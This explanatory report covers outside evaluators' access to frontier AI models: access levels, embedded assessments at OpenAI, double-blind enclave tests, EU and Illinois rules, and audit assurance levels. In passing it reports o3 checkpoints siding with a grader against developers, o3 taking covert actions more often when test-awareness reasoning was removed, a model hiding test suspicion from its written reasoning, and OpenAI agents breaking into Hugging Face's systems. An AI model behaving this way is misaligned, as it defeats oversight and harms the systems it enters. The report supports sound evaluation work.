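*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each of which includes the ones below it. For each kind of access, the table gives its level and a question that evaluators could newly answer with it.

| Access | A question it could answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
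| Public product | How often does the product multiply random pairs correctly? | None |
| System prompt and list of tools | Could the product have used a calculator? | 1 |
| Version without safeguards | Can the model answer questions that the product refuses? | 1 |
| Unedited reasoning | Did the model write out partial products before it answered? | 1 |
| Copies saved during training | At what stage did the ability appear? | 1 |
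| Log probabilities | When a digit was wrong, how probable was the right one? | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | Does an ability that no prompt brought out appear after a little training? | 2 |
| Internal values of the model | Does changing one alter the answer as a proposed mechanism predicts? | 3 |
| Detailed contents of the training data | Were the test problems in it? | 3 |
| Full internal test reports | Did the company publish only its best results? | 3 |

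Evaluators need far fewer queries if they can see a model's log probabilities. If a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 90 per cent, 100 attempts will usually produce between 84 and 96 right answers, which gives only a rough estimate of that probability. The log probability gives the exact figure from one query.

Fine-tuning can show that a model's repeated failures were due to poor elicitation, but the amount of training matters. Suppose a model never multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly, then gets 90 per cent of new pairs right after training on 50 worked examples. It probably had most of the ability already. The same score after a million examples would show only that the model can learn to multiply.

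Evaluators with access to copies of a model saved during training, called *checkpoints*, can find changes that a test of the finished model would miss. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 in which a grader rewarded the model's answers. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40 per cent of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87 per cent of the time.

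Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly feasible for companies and level 3 experimental. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried level 3's internal access on a closed model.

### What evaluators ask for and what they get

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo tested whether this recognition causes changes in o3's behaviour by editing the model's written reasoning, which cannot be done through ordinary queries. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

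Reading the reasoning isn't always enough either. In one analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal values that it suspected a test 6.5 per cent of the time, but its written reasoning mentioned this only 0.8 per cent of the time. Apollo therefore asks for access to internal values, as well as unedited reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to get whatever a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this access because it carries out such evaluations itself, but its experiment supports the request.

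In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will work inside the company.

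The agreements give the outside evaluators more access than most evaluators have had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying training, testing and internal use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including checkpoints and records of misbehaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models, which goes beyond what Charnock and colleagues had seen in January.

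All of this access falls short of an employee's, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says explicitly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a few models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests. One critic told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

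### Why companies limit access

Security is the main reason companies limit deeper access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who studies a company's safety filters learns how to get around them, and that log probabilities can reveal a model's hidden width, as Carlini and colleagues showed. People who evaluate several companies may also unintentionally carry trade secrets between them. Evaluations also take up employees' time and may delay a release.

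Some companies have also argued that outsiders don't need deeper access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than looking at its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google was right that evaluators can't learn a model's error rate in multiplication from the code, but they could learn whether the system uses a calculator.

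Auditors can do much of this work without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors run their analyses through a special API, or develop them on a mock model and have the company run them on the real one. Auditors could also work in secure rooms on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality rules could follow those for financial auditors. Auditors may still remember what they saw, but companies already face this risk with employees, whom rivals regularly try to hire.

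AVERI and Google tried a technical solution in 2026, in what they call a double-blind evaluation. They used an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Mint Research describes the procedure:

1. Both sides agree on the code that the enclave will run. Each may hide sections that contain trade secrets, but a hidden section may use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
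2. The hardware produces a signed record of the code it has loaded, so that both sides can confirm nobody has swapped it.
3. The encrypted questions and model weights enter the enclave, and the model answers.
4. AVERI alone decrypts and grades the answers.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that was run without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the model's weights. The paper presents this method as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. The method could have helped the ARC Prize Foundation, which declined to test Claude Fable 5 because it wanted to keep its questions private.

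The pilot fell short of its design. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the hardware record, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was small enough to fit on one graphics chip. AVERI sent Google a confidential report, and neither published a score. The enclave protected the questions, but AVERI received only the model's answers and got no deeper view of it.

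### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how its signatories can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those models' reasoning. The Code doesn't specify what access each evaluation needs, but it allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose their three levels of access as a reading of those terms.

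These rules concern *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks or losing control of a model. They don't give anyone a right to check an ordinary capability claim, such as the claim that a model can multiply.

Illinois has gone further in one respect by making outside audits compulsory. Mint Research reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audits check compliance, so they may confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without testing whether its published scores are accurate.

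### When access fails to produce evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a doubt about all these arrangements. The quality of the evidence depends partly on how long access lasts. Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Finding nothing in that time is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

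The company may also decide which questions outside evaluators can ask. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Mint Research reports that their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI said that training had reinforced the behaviour, but the investigators could not test that explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has since published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

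Limits on publication can also distort the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that any company could have withdrawn partway through. Suppose 20 companies take part, 10 would get good reports, and 5 of the other 10 withdraw. Readers would see 10 good reports out of 15, or 67 per cent instead of 50, even if every published report was accurate. METR also let companies remove non-public details, and mentioned a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions.

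Such edits do not necessarily change a finding. At OpenAI's request, METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft from a review of OpenAI's methods without changing the review's conclusions. Other restrictions matter more. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the oversight committee of OpenAI's foundation will receive the full report. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

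Evaluators may also have reasons to please the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether the company will invite them back. These incentives are not evidence that any evaluator has been lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. AVERI refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their APIs. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which companies pay for audits but do not choose the auditor.

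*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that describe how far readers can rely on an audit. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What an audit could detect | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
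| 2 | Selective reporting of good results; careless safety practices | Sophisticated fraud; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4 | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time of writing. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

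At level 2, auditors verify that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, whereas at level 1 they rely heavily on what the company tells them. This difference affects every capability claim. Even an honest company may change a model between the audit and the release. An enclave's signed record doesn't solve this, because it shows which code ran during the test, not what customers receive later. An auditor could compare the audited copy with the public product using the methods for detecting changes in an API, as long as both run with the same settings.

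### What evaluators have to report

Readers can judge an audit only if they know the conditions it was done under. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should disclose their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each report to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and they want those conclusions to lapse automatically if a key assumption no longer holds.

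Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. It will also say what further access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. For example, if an auditor reported no sign that a model had used a calculator, readers would need to know whether the company had let her see the model's tool-use records.
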